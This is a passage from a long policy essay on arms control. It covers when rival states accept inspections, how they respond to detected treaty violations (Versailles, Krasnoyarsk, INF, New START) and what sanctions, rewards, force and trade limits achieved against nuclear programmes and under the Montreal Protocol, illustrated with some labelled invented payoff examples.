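Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies, covering every major type of weapon. Some changed category as they developed, which gives 29 cases. Covering every major type guards against choosing only examples that fit the theory, but most of the cases are ordinary weapons that are easy to recognise and widely used. Only five fall in the dead zone, and one of those, biotechnology, is under a treaty, though one without inspections. The classifications are also Vaynman and Volpe's own judgements. Their results support the theory but don't show how much of the difference between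 technologies it explains. They expect AI to fall in the dead zone, and suggest that for such technologies governments may do better to restrict what states do than what they possess.

### Why agreements come when they do

The nature of a weapon changes slowly, so it cannot explain why two rivals reject inspections for years and then suddenly accept them. In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state knows exactly how tempted the other is to cheat, but real governments have to guess. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues that upheaval in a rival's domestic politics, such as a new leader or public unrest, makes an agreement more likely because it makes this guess less certain.

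The effect depends on what a government believed before. A government that trusted its rival may have relied on an informal understanding. Once it has doubts, it hedges by writing the understanding down and adding light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports. A government that was sure its rival would cheat had no reason to negotiate. Once it is less sure, it may risk an agreement, but only with intensive monitoring.

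An invented example shows how doubt can help. Suppose a state gains 3 from a deal if its rival is honest and loses 4 if its rival cheats. Intensive inspections reduce that loss to 1 but expose some of the state's secrets, a loss of 0.5. The figures below show the state's expected payoff from each kind of deal, compared with 0 for no deal.

| Chance that the rival cheats | Deal without inspections | Deal with inspections |
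|---|---|---|
| 90% | −3.3 | −1.1 |
| 60% | −1.2 | +0.1 |

At 60 per cent, the state still expects its rival to cheat, but an agreement with inspections is now just worthwhile, even if the state doesn't believe the new leader is a reformer.

Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. The book also examines agreements between India and Pakistan and between Israel and Egypt, so the argument does not rest on the superpowers alone. The argument is about averages, and political change often occurs without an agreement. For example, the Soviet Union changed leaders in 1982 and again in early 1984, and the first INF talks collapsed between those changes.

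In 1987, however, both sides had reason for doubt. Reagan's advisers were arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate, while Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's falling popularity and the Iran-Contra scandal over secret arms sales. By then the Americans also had a workable way to monitor the missile factory. In late 1983, just after the first talks broke down, the Pentagon had asked Sandia National Laboratory, a government weapons laboratory, for ideas.

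## What happens when a rival is caught breaking a treaty?

Detecting a violation does not undo it. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, addressed this problem in "After Detection—What?", published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961. He argued that a government tempted to cheat considers how others will react, as well as whether they will notice. Good inspections won't stop a government that thinks it can discourage, get around or put up with that reaction. The history of treaties between rivals mostly supports his pessimism, though in one case the violator eventually backed down.

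### Why injured states hesitate

*The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a study by Iklé (1960) for the research institute RAND, describes four kinds of consequence that a detected violation can have. World opinion may turn against the violator. The injured country may react politically, take military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, or go beyond restoring it. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, explains why Iklé expected trouble with each.

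Iklé thought world opinion was weak because people forget quickly and need evidence that looks authoritative and impartial. Roberts adds that America's allies have often doubted its evidence, partly because arguing about evidence is easier than agreeing to punish a violator.

The injured government may have larger plans that depend on the violator and not want to risk them over a breach that has already happened. Economic and political sanctions might deter a cautious government but not an adventurous one. *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026), a paper for the hawkish National Institute for Public Policy, cites Iklé for another reason not to respond. A government that announces a violation may have to ask for more defence spending and admit that a treaty it championed has failed.

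Restoring the military balance is a weak deterrent to cheating. If a state secretly builds a banned missile, its rival can build one too, but then the cheat is no worse off than if there had been no treaty. Iklé summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". To deter cheating, the rival would have to build up its forces further, until the cheat regretted the breach. The rival's voters would have to pay more for defence and accept a greater risk of an arms race. Iklé expected many of them to object that this made nuclear war more likely.

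An example with invented numbers shows why the response matters. Suppose a state gains 10 by cheating rather than complying, unless others detect it and respond, in which case it loses L. Let q be the chance of detection multiplied by the chance of a response once cheating is detected. The state gains nothing on average by cheating if qL is at least 10(1 − q).

| Chance of detection | Chance of a response after detection | Smallest loss that deters cheating |
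|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 1.1 |
| 90% | 40% | 17.8 |
| 90% | 20% | 45.6 |
| 100% | 20% | 40.0 |

Even perfect detection does little to deter cheating if a response is unlikely. Doubling the chance of a response from 20 to 40 per cent cuts the penalty needed to deter cheating by more than half.

### German rearmament

The Treaty of Versailles, signed in June 1919, limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, submarines, military aircraft and a general staff. Allied inspectors could go anywhere in the country at any time. The army destroyed nearly all its tanks and heavy guns, but *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) also describes constant evasion. The general staff carried on as the "Troops Office". The arms maker Krupp designed new tanks and called them tractors. Almost 1,000 German pilots, mechanics and engineers trained at a secret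 base in the Soviet Union.

The only Allied threat that worked was to occupy German territory. When the Allies made it in 1920, Germany quickly met most of their demands, and in 1921 a new German government accepted a similar ultimatum. But Britain and France seldom agreed for long. France wanted strict enforcement, while Britain thought the treaty too harsh and worried more about communism and French dominance of Europe than about a German revival.

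In December 1924 the inspectors reported that Germany had rebuilt its general staff, trained volunteers and kept too many weapons. The Allies responded mainly with a new treaty ten months later. In the Locarno Pact, Germany promised to respect its western borders and keep its troops out of the Rhineland, the region next to France. Allied troops began to leave the Rhineland in January 1926, and the inspectors went home a year later with most of their complaints unresolved. Just before they left, Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of government, described the evasions to the German parliament, including the secret work with the Soviet Union, but his speech did not delay their departure.

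Hitler expanded the secret programmes when he took power in 1933 and openly rejected the treaty's military limits in March 1935. Britain and France protested, but three months later Britain signed a naval agreement that let Germany build a fleet 35 per cent the size of Britain's, including the submarines that Versailles had banned. When German troops entered the Rhineland in March 1936, France was willing to fight only if Britain joined, and Britain referred the matter to the League of Nations. France had also greatly overestimated German strength. According to Koch and colleagues, historians agree that military action would have succeeded quickly.

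Germany broke the naval agreement too. It announced that the battleship *Bismarck* would displace 35,000 tons, but the ship actually displaced 41,700. Dodge recounts that a senior British naval officer who had helped negotiate the agreement called the signatories' good faith the main safeguard. The British began to see how wrong they had been only after they sank the ship and questioned the survivors.

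Versailles differs from most arms treaties because the winners of a war imposed it, and few Germans ever accepted it as legitimate. Strict enforcement would also have been risky in the 1920s. Koch and colleagues think Britain was probably right to fear that a long occupation would destabilise Germany. That was a much weaker excuse for inaction by 1936, when the violation was open and dangerous and the Allies could still have reversed it easily.

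### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty required new early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outward. This rule was meant to stop either side from preparing a nationwide missile defence, because large radars take years to build and would be the first visible sign of one. In July 1983 American intelligence found a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and facing north-east across Soviet territory. One of its buildings would eventually be 270 feet tall. Work had probably begun in 1981 or 1982, but American analysts had no particular reason to search that area.

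Within months the United States raised the matter in the commission the two countries had set up to discuss compliance. Soviet delegates replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. This was hard to believe, since the radar faced the horizon and could not detect objects directly overhead. President Reagan told Congress in January 1984 that it was "almost certainly" a violation, and a year later he called it a violation without qualification.

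Former Soviet officials say the radar at Krasnoyarsk was meant to fill a gap in early warning. Building at the legal site, Norilsk in the far north, would have been difficult and expensive because of the permafrost. The officials expected the United States to notice the radar and treat the violation as a technicality. Pentagon officials suspected the radar was really meant to help direct a nationwide missile defence.

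The Soviet Union then tried to bargain. In 1985 it offered to stop construction if the United States stopped work on radars in Greenland and Britain. In 1988 it offered to remove the equipment if the United States promised not to leave the treaty, and later offered to turn the site into an international space centre. The United States rejected each offer and insisted that the radar come down. In September 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed without conditions. A month later, six years into the dispute, his foreign minister told the Soviet parliament that the radar was a clear violation.

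The United States imposed only mild penalties. In 1986 Reagan stopped observing the limits of SALT II, which the United States had never ratified, but he cited Soviet violations in general. In March 1987 he called compliance an essential condition for any new arms agreement, but he signed one that December. The Pentagon wanted the United States to declare a "material breach", which under the Vienna Convention entitles the other party to suspend or end a treaty. The State Department objected, and Reagan never did so. In August 1988, however, the United States said it could not conclude a treaty on long-range missiles while the radar stood.

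Koch and colleagues attribute the outcome to steady pressure at the highest level and Gorbachev's desire for better relations with the West. Dodge attributes it to political change in Moscow and gives American pressure almost no credit. Neither pressure nor political change seems sufficient alone. American complaints achieved nothing before Gorbachev took office in March 1985, and he defended the radar for his first four years in power. Pressure probably helped by keeping the dispute alive until a Soviet government wanted something that the radar made harder to get. Roberts reviewed forty years of arms control and found few cases in which a violator had returned to compliance without a change of regime.

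It also helped that the treaty had only two parties. America's allies agreed that the radar was illegal but doubted that it was part of a plan for nationwide defence. This made little difference because Washington did not need their consent to keep insisting. In the 1920s, by contrast, Germany could exploit every disagreement between Britain and France.

### The end of the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and Russia inherited the Soviet obligations. In July 2014, after at least a year of private meetings, the State Department publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, so the accusation rested on American intelligence. Officials refused to publish the evidence to protect their sources, which made it harder to persuade anyone else.

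Acton (2014), in *How to Respond to Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, argued within days that leaving the treaty would help Russia. Russia had complained about the treaty for a decade but had stayed in it, presumably because leaving would harm it diplomatically. The United States did not need the banned missiles because it already had similar ones on ships and aircraft. Acton proposed giving Russia perhaps six months to correct the violation. If it did not, the United States would test a new cruise-missile detection system, with radars on tethered airships, in Eastern Europe. If Russia then deployed its missile, the United States would keep the airships there and add interceptors, so that Russia gained nothing from the violation.

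The Obama administration stayed in the treaty but took no public countermeasures, though it considered economic and military ones. It did not convene the treaty's compliance commission, which had not met since 2003, until 2016. *After the INF Treaty* (Ryan 2017) reports that American officials gave Russia the names of the companies that made the missile and the coordinates of its tests. Russia denied the violation. By early 2017 it reportedly had two battalions armed with the missile. Congress then authorised $58 million for research on an American equivalent, without the tests that would clearly have broken the treaty.

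Russia responded with accusations about American drones, rocket boosters and a missile-defence site in Romania. The site used a type of launcher that can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles from ships. The United States replied that the land version could not, partly because its software was different. Ryan thought the two countries might be almost equally at fault, but by his own account Russia had apparently tested and deployed a banned missile, while the United States had at most an untested capability that it had not intended to create. Still, Russia's accusation about the launcher was difficult to disprove from outside.

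The United States withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019, five years after publicly accusing Russia of testing a banned missile. Russia kept the missile and got rid of a treaty it disliked without having to leave first. In 2024 Germany agreed to host American intermediate-range missiles, so Russia may yet face the kind of weapon the treaty had removed from Europe. If that was a punishment, it came too late to deter the violation.

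### New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited their long-range nuclear weapons and let each side inspect the other's. Before the Senate approved it, the State Department argued that Russia would have good reason not to cheat, because the United States could respond by loading large numbers of extra warheads onto its missiles and bombers.

Russia later refused to admit inspectors, and in early 2023 the State Department called this a violation. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, President Putin suspended Russia's part in the treaty. The United States announced countermeasures in June, including withholding information the treaty required it to share, but it did not load extra warheads.

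Bonnie Jenkins, then the State Department's senior arms control official, said there was no evidence that Russia was not complying. Dodge objects that evidence was bound to be scarce once Russia shut the inspectors out. Two American negotiators wrote that the suspension did not jeopardise the United States' supreme interests, a claim Dodge calls absurd. She has a point about evidence, because satellites can show how many silos and submarines there are but not how many warheads a missile carries. But losing information about an arsenal is less serious than knowing that it has grown, and loading extra warheads might have started the build-up the treaty was meant to prevent.

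In 2014 Acton warned against retaliating for Russia's INF violation by cutting off New START, because Russia might respond by ending inspections. The United States kept New START. Russia still ended inspections, but they had continued for several years after the accusation, so keeping the treaty may have been worthwhile.

New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. In August, Dodge was still asking what steps the United States would take towards a successor.

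### Punish, persuade or deny the gain

In these cases, the injured governments usually knew enough to act long before they did anything that could change the violator's mind, so slow detection was seldom the main problem.

| Violation | Time to response | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| German evasions, reported in December 1924 | Ten months | A new treaty, then the withdrawal of troops and inspectors | Evasion continued and later accelerated |
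| Hitler's open rearmament, March 1935 | Protests at once, a naval agreement in three months | Looser limits | Germany broke those too |
| Krasnoyarsk radar, found in July 1983 | A few months | Six years of diplomatic pressure | The Soviet Union dismantled it |
| Russian cruise missile, known by 2013 | At least a year to a public accusation, five more to withdrawal | Talks, research funding, then withdrawal | Russia kept the missile and the treaty ended |
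| Suspension of New START, February 2023 | Four months | Withholding information | Inspections did not resume and the treaty expired |

Scholars distinguish three models for dealing with non-compliance. The managerial model, which Chayes and Chayes defended, relies on consultation and practical help. In the transformational model, members begin with an undemanding agreement and keep difficult states inside it, hoping that the habit of cooperating will change what those states want. Locarno resembled this model, because Britain and France began to treat Germany as a partner in the hope that it would behave like one. The punitive model relies on penalties.

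The response depends heavily on the scale of the breach and on who committed it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the bans on biological and chemical weapons, small breaches have tended to lead to consultation, even where the treaty provided for something stronger, while large ones have tended to set off the procedures in the text. When South Korea disclosed secret nuclear experiments in 2004, the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency only expressed concern, whereas it reported Iraq's much larger programme to the UN Security Council in 1991. The Council's five permanent members and their allies have in effect been immune from punishment. Russia could have vetoed any Council penalty for its conduct under the INF Treaty or New START, so any response had to come from the United States and its allies.

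Dodge concludes that better inspections can't solve a basically political problem. In her view, authoritarian governments ignore treaties that become inconvenient, and democracies are slow to object because they want to protect the treaties they have promoted. Koch and colleagues recommend that before signing a treaty, the United States should work out which violations are likely and how it would respond to each. They also recommend that it avoid threats it isn't prepared to carry out. This is sensible advice, though Dodge notes that one administration can't commit the next to a particular response.

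Their evidence is less useful for judging how often treaties fail. Koch and colleagues studied only violations, so they could not count the states that considered cheating and decided against it. Dodge also contrasts American compliance with Russian cheating, but Perkovich, in *No Losers*, points out that the United States has tended to withdraw from agreements rather than cheat on them. It left the ABM Treaty in 2002, when Russia was complying. Withdrawal is lawful and open, unlike secret cheating, but both can harm a country that has limited its weapons in reliance on a treaty.

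Cheating may also be a sign that the balance of forces has shifted against one side since it signed. Perkovich suggests that Russia may have seen the INF Treaty this way, and that the parties may need to adjust the balance to preserve an agreement. In 2017 Putin complained that the treaty had been one-sided because the United States had kept missiles at sea and in the air that the Soviet Union lacked. But a state that wins better terms by cheating has a reason to cheat again. Britain gave Germany better terms in the 1935 naval agreement, and Germany exceeded those too.

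Acton's proposal would have avoided rewarding Russia. In Iklé's terms it was a form of restoration, which he considered a weak deterrent. But a violator also has to pay for the weapon. In the example above, suppose the chance of detection is 90 per cent and the injured state is certain to cancel the cheat's advantage, without punishing it further. The cheat can then expect to gain only 1, so it has no reason to build a weapon that costs 2. If the injured state instead threatens a loss of 17.8 but carries out the threat only one time in five, the cheat can expect to gain about 5. A modest but certain response can therefore deter better than a harsh but doubtful one. A democracy might also find it easier to approve interceptors that protect an ally than a new arms race.

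This works only if the injured state can cancel the violator's advantage. Acton's airships were still in development, and no existing defence could reliably offset a large increase in Russia's long-range nuclear arsenal.

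## What works on states that stay out, leave or defy inspectors?

Governments that want another state to give up a weapon, or to join a treaty against it, can withhold supplies, offer rewards, impose sanctions, limit trade or use force. They have tried all of these against nuclear programmes, with mixed results. The Montreal Protocol, an agreement on refrigerants and spray-can gases, was the most successful treaty at drawing in outsiders, using trade limits and payments.

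### What staying out cost India, Pakistan and Israel

India, Pakistan and Israel did not violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty when they built nuclear weapons, because they never signed it. Other governments still penalized them, though very unevenly.

India stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the main consequence was lost nuclear trade. In 1974 it tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, and the main nuclear exporters set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate limits on their sales. For three decades India struggled to buy reactors and uranium abroad. In 2008, at the urging of the United States, the group exempted India from its main restriction, although India had kept its weapons and still refused to sign the treaty.

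The United States was less willing to penalise Pakistan for its nuclear programme when it needed Pakistan's help. American sanctions in 1977 and 1978 failed to stop the programme. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan and largely set the nuclear issue aside. It cut off most aid in 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, by which time Pakistan could already build a bomb.

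Israel was penalized the least. It has never openly tested a nuclear weapon or admitted to having one, and by most accounts President Nixon privately agreed in 1969 to stop pressing it as long as it kept quiet. A government looking at these three cases could reasonably conclude that the United States eventually forgives a country for refusing the rules if it needs that country.

### Sanctions that work before anyone imposes them

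The wider record of sanctions looks just as poor. *ISSF Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019) discusses a book by the political scientist Nicholas Miller, who found that American sanctions succeeded in only three of 22 cases where a nuclear weapons programme had already begun.

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argued that this figure leaves out most of what sanctions achieve, because they work mainly by deterring states from starting nuclear weapons programs. He used data on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, his own list of American sanctions episodes, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that required penalties for states seeking the bomb, which made the threat believable. States that relied on the United States for trade, aid or troops then had too much to lose. The states that went ahead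 anyway were mostly isolated ones that sanctions could hardly hurt, so the sanctions the United States did impose usually failed.

A leader in this position compares the value of the weapon, V, with the expected harm from sanctions, which is the chance that the United States will impose them, p, multiplied by the damage they would do, D. In this invented example, V is 5.

| State | p | D | Expected cost | Starts a programme? |
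|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on the United States, threat not believable | 0.1 | 20 | 2 | Yes |
| Depends on the United States, threat believable | 0.5 | 20 | 10 | No |
| Does not depend on it, threat believable | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | Yes |

Suppose 30 dependent states and ten independent ones all want the bomb. A believable threat of sanctions stops the 30, and the United States then imposes sanctions on the other ten. If one of those ten gives up, the visible success rate is 10 per cent, although sanctions, threatened or imposed, have stopped 31 of the 40 states.

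The timing fits this account. Nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since, according to Nicholas Miller of Brown University. Miller adds that no country firmly aligned with the United States has started one since the late 1970s.

South Korea and Taiwan began their programmes before the threat of sanctions was believable, and both eventually backed down. Miller (2014), a doctoral thesis, concludes that sanctions can stop a running programme when the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of punishment. This can take years. American officials secretly pressed Taiwan's premier, Chiang Ching-kuo, in 1976, 1977 and 1978, with incomplete success according to the Carnegie Endowment (2007). Taiwan gave up only in 1988, after one of its nuclear scientists defected to the United States with details of the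 programme.

The pattern may have other explanations. A country that hosts American troops has more to lose from sanctions, but it also has less need for its own bomb. American protection alone can't explain the change in the late 1970s, though, because South Korea already had that protection when it started its programme. Export controls also tightened in those years, but Miller replies that they applied to everyone, while new programmes stopped only among states close to the United States.

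The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably also contributed. In Miller's statistical model, membership of the treaty and dependence on the United States each significantly reduced the odds that a state would seek the bomb. He doubts that the treaty was enough by itself, since Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all began programmes between 1970 and 1976, when it was already in force. His evidence is weakest on what leaders were thinking. Julia Macdonald, a reviewer in the roundtable, pointed out that he mostly infers their reasons from their behaviour, and Miller agreed that more documents from inside those governments would help.

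Civilian nuclear power may also make states easier to deter. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found that states with nuclear energy programmes were no more likely than others to seek nuclear weapons. Such programmes attract monitoring, and other countries can cut off supplies to them.

### How North Korea got the bomb

North Korea had very little for the United States to cut off, and it had China next door. Miller and Narang (2018), in *North Korea Defied the Theoretical Odds*, trace its nuclear programme to the early 1960s, when the Soviet Union and China both refused its requests for help with a bomb. By the end of the 1970s it had decided to build its own reactor. Export controls could do little to stop it, because North Korea copied British and Belgian designs from published information and chose a type that ran on natural uranium and needed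 no heavy water, which reduced its dependence on foreign suppliers.

In 1985 the Soviet Union, at the United States' urging, persuaded North Korea to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty in exchange for power reactors. North Korea then put off inspections until 1992. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then found signs that it had made more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea refused to show them several suspected waste sites, and in March 1993 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty. China would not support UN sanctions, partly because it feared that a collapse in North Korea would send refugees across the border.

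The strongest restraint on the programme came from a bargain. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium plants, admitted inspectors and stayed in the treaty. The United States promised fuel oil, help with two power reactors that were harder to use for making weapons, and a gradual move to normal relations. The freeze lasted eight years. But American oil shipments were repeatedly late, work on the reactors fell behind and few sanctions ended, partly because Congress disliked the deal. In the late 1990s North Korea began secretly buying equipment to enrich uranium, the other route to a bomb, from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Since the American delays and the secret purchases overlapped, it's hard to say whether North Korea would have cheated on a deal that the United States had kept.

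The United States confronted North Korea about the enrichment programme in 2002, and the deal collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. The UN imposed sanctions for its nuclear programme only after that test. China's trade with North Korea grew dramatically between 2006 and 2014, which weakened the sanctions. By 2017 North Korea had carried out six nuclear tests, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that it might have as many as 60 weapons. Its doctrine now allows it to strike first if it believes a nuclear attack on its leadership is imminent, according to The Cipher Brief.

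Miller and Narang conclude that a poor and badly run state can build a bomb if it has a powerful protector and enough time. They think governments should pay more attention to rewards in such cases, since sanctions are weak against isolated states.

### Libya and the problem of keeping a promise

Libya did give up its nuclear programme. Its ruler, Muammar Qaddafi, announced the decision in December 2003 after about nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States. Several pressures may have contributed. Years of sanctions for the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, had damaged Libya's economy. An American-led coalition had just invaded Iraq, and in October 2003 Western officials had seized a ship carrying enrichment equipment to Libya. Libya also had less to surrender than North Korea. Braut-Hegghammer argues that Qaddafi, to protect himself from coups, had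 weakened the state so much that it could not supervise a nuclear programme properly.

In return, Libya received sanctions relief and informal assurances about its security. Eight years later, in 2011, a US-backed NATO air campaign helped rebels overthrow Qaddafi. NATO said it was protecting civilians from his forces. But a leader deciding whether to disarm will notice that Qaddafi lost power after disarming, and may not care much about NATO's reasons.

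A threat of sanctions deters a state only if it can avoid them by complying. In the example above, let r be the chance that the United States will punish the state even if it holds back. The deterrent is then (p − r) × D. If p is 0.5 and r is 0.3, even a dependent state with a D of 20 expects to save only 4 by complying, which is less than the weapon is worth to it.

In *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Center for a New American Security, 2019), Miller says he thinks the United States has made this mistake repeatedly. Iraq remained under sanctions after it dismantled its weapons programmes, and North Korea got its promised benefits late or not at all. He proposes consulting Congress before making a deal, so that the next administration is less likely to abandon it, and lifting sanctions quickly once a state complies. He also suggests treating nuclear weapons separately from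 other disputes, which would be difficult with a government that sponsors armed groups or imprisons foreigners.

### Iran after the deal

Iran belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and for several years it accepted unusually close inspection. In a 2015 deal with six world powers, it agreed to shut down about two-thirds of its enrichment machines, ship out most of its enriched uranium and keep the rest far below weapons grade. The other parties lifted many of their sanctions. American officials estimated that Iran would then need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months.

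President Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the evidence showed Iran was complying. Iran waited a year, then began to exceed the limits. In 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons. The IAEA estimated that by June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of the 60 per cent material.

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States later joined in. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

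The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be running. But Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium and has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites ever since (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). In the quarter before the IAEA board met in November 2026, inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

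Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war on 18 June, and a few days later the head of the IAEA expected inspections to go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). The two sides had given themselves 60 days to reach a final agreement, but that period ended on 17 August without one. Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026) called the fate of the talks unclear. In early December Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that Iran had no IAEA inspectors and that its leader had not authorised talks, according to *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state outlet. He also said Iran had the expertise to rebuild its damaged plants.

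Iran may now leave the treaty as well. *Iran considers exiting Non-Proliferation Treaty* (John, 2026) reports that members of its parliament were pressing for a bill to withdraw in September, many of them arguing that membership brought only losses. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said that month that the country had made no decision and still observed a religious decree against nuclear weapons. By November he was suggesting that Iran could withdraw if fighting resumed, according to *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

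The 2015 deal left Iran with working enrichment plants but let outsiders see what they were producing. The bombing removed the plants, but outsiders also lost much of that knowledge. Whether the deal or the bombing left Iran further from a bomb depends largely on what happened to the 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

### Does force do better than rewards?

*Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)* (2026), an article on the North Korea website 38 North, argues that force decided these cases. In June 1994 South Korea's president, Kim Young-sam, learned that the United States planned to strike the North's nuclear plants at Yongbyon. He summoned the American ambassador and pleaded against it, because he expected a war that would kill countless people. Fourteen years later, he told an American diplomat that a strike would have left everyone better off. His two successors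 also ruled out force. Israel, by contrast, bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007 before it attacked Iran.

The article acknowledges that nearly all of South Korea lies within range of the North's artillery and short-range missiles, a danger Israel never faced from Iraq or Iran. Iraq is a bigger problem for its argument. Saddam Hussein responded to the 1981 attack with a larger, secret programme that took a war and inspections to stop ten years later. The threat of force did not stop North Korea either. Defectors said Kim Jong Il spent much of March 1993 in a military bunker, so he probably took the danger of an American attack seriously, but the programme continued until Washington offered him something.

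*The Right Tool for the Job* (Petrovics, 2021) compared the tools statistically across states that sought nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2012. For each year, Petrovics recorded which policies a state faced and whether it expanded or cut back its plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium the following year.

| Policy | Cut back: without the policy → with it | Expanded: without the policy → with it |
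|---|---|---|
| Nuclear sanctions | 9.1% → 6.3% | 14.4% → 16.4% |
| Military threats | 8.1% → 7.7% | 14.4% → 23.1% |
| Military force | 6.5% → 8.6% | 10.5% → over 16% |
| Civilian nuclear cooperation | 5% → over 12% | No increase in risk |
| Limited defence agreements | 6% → over 13% | No increase in risk |

Petrovics concludes that lasting cooperation works best and coercion often backfires. Simple foreign aid did not help, which she takes to mean that a lasting relationship matters more than a payment. But these raw percentages are weak evidence about causes. The row for threats rests on only 26 observations. The state expanded its plants in six of them, compared with about four expected at the ordinary rate. Governments also tend to offer cooperation to states that are already softening and to threaten the most determined ones, so cooperation would look better even if neither had any effect.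 The data also leave out states that never started a programme, and Miller thinks sanctions have most of their effect on those states.

Miller regards rewards as less effective than sanctions. In the roundtable on his book, Andrew Coe objected that the two should work under matching conditions, because sanctions lower the value of seeking a bomb and rewards raise the value of not seeking one. He thought rewards had failed with France and Pakistan because both expected to receive them whatever they did. On this view, rewards, like sanctions, have to depend on whether the state seeks a bomb.

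### Why almost every country joined the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 met both conditions. It phased out the ozone-destroying gases then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Members had to stop trading those gases, and later many products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to pay those countries' costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since provided more than $4 billion, and by 2009 every UN member had ratified the treaty.

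Barrett argues that the trade limits changed countries' incentives. Each country would otherwise prefer to let the others pay for protecting the ozone layer, but the limits make staying out more costly as more countries join, until the remaining outsiders are better off joining too.

Imagine 100 identical countries. Phasing out the gases costs each one 10 more than it gains from its own cut. Trade between any two countries is worth 0.25 to each, and members don't trade with outsiders. If m of the other 99 countries have joined, a country that joins pays 10 and loses its trade with the 99 − m outsiders. A country that stays out loses its trade with the m members. Joining is better when

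10 + 0.25(99 − m) < 0.25m,

which means that m must be at least 70. With 60 members, joining costs 19.75 and staying out costs 15, so an outsider stays out. With 80, joining costs 14.75 and staying out costs 20, so it joins. The same calculation works in reverse. If membership falls below the threshold, the remaining members have a reason to leave.

The treaty's design helped it start above that threshold, because it could not take effect until countries that used at least two-thirds of the gases had ratified it. The threat to cut off trade was also believable. Once most countries had joined, members lost little by refusing to trade with the rest, and doing so kept factories from moving abroad to escape the rules.

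The problem was also easier to solve than that of nuclear weapons because a few companies made most of the gases and were developing substitutes. The American government also estimated that a phase-out would benefit the United States far more than it cost, even if no other country acted.

### The missing CFC-11

Near-universal membership of the Montreal Protocol did not prevent cheating. The treaty banned production of CFC-11, a gas used mainly to make insulating foam, worldwide from 2010, and countries had reported making almost none since 2006. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that the amount in the air was falling much more slowly than expected. They calculated that emissions after 2012 were about 13,000 tonnes a year higher than in the previous decade, a rise of roughly 25 per cent.

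The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted foam manufacturers in China, many of which admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked better. In 2019 a team led by the atmospheric chemist Matthew Rigby used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace a rise in emissions of about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. There were too few monitoring stations elsewhere to locate the rest.

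China's government inspected factories, closed illegal plants and prosecuted some of the people responsible. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000 tonnes, and emissions from eastern China returned to their pre-2013 level. Much of the remainder came from old foam and refrigerators.

The other members never had to cut off China's trade. The cheats seem to have been private companies that a capable government could close down, and China had little to gain from protecting them. Escaped gas also crosses borders, so foreign scientists could detect it without China's permission, though they took about six years to notice the rise.

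### A climate treaty with no hold on outsiders

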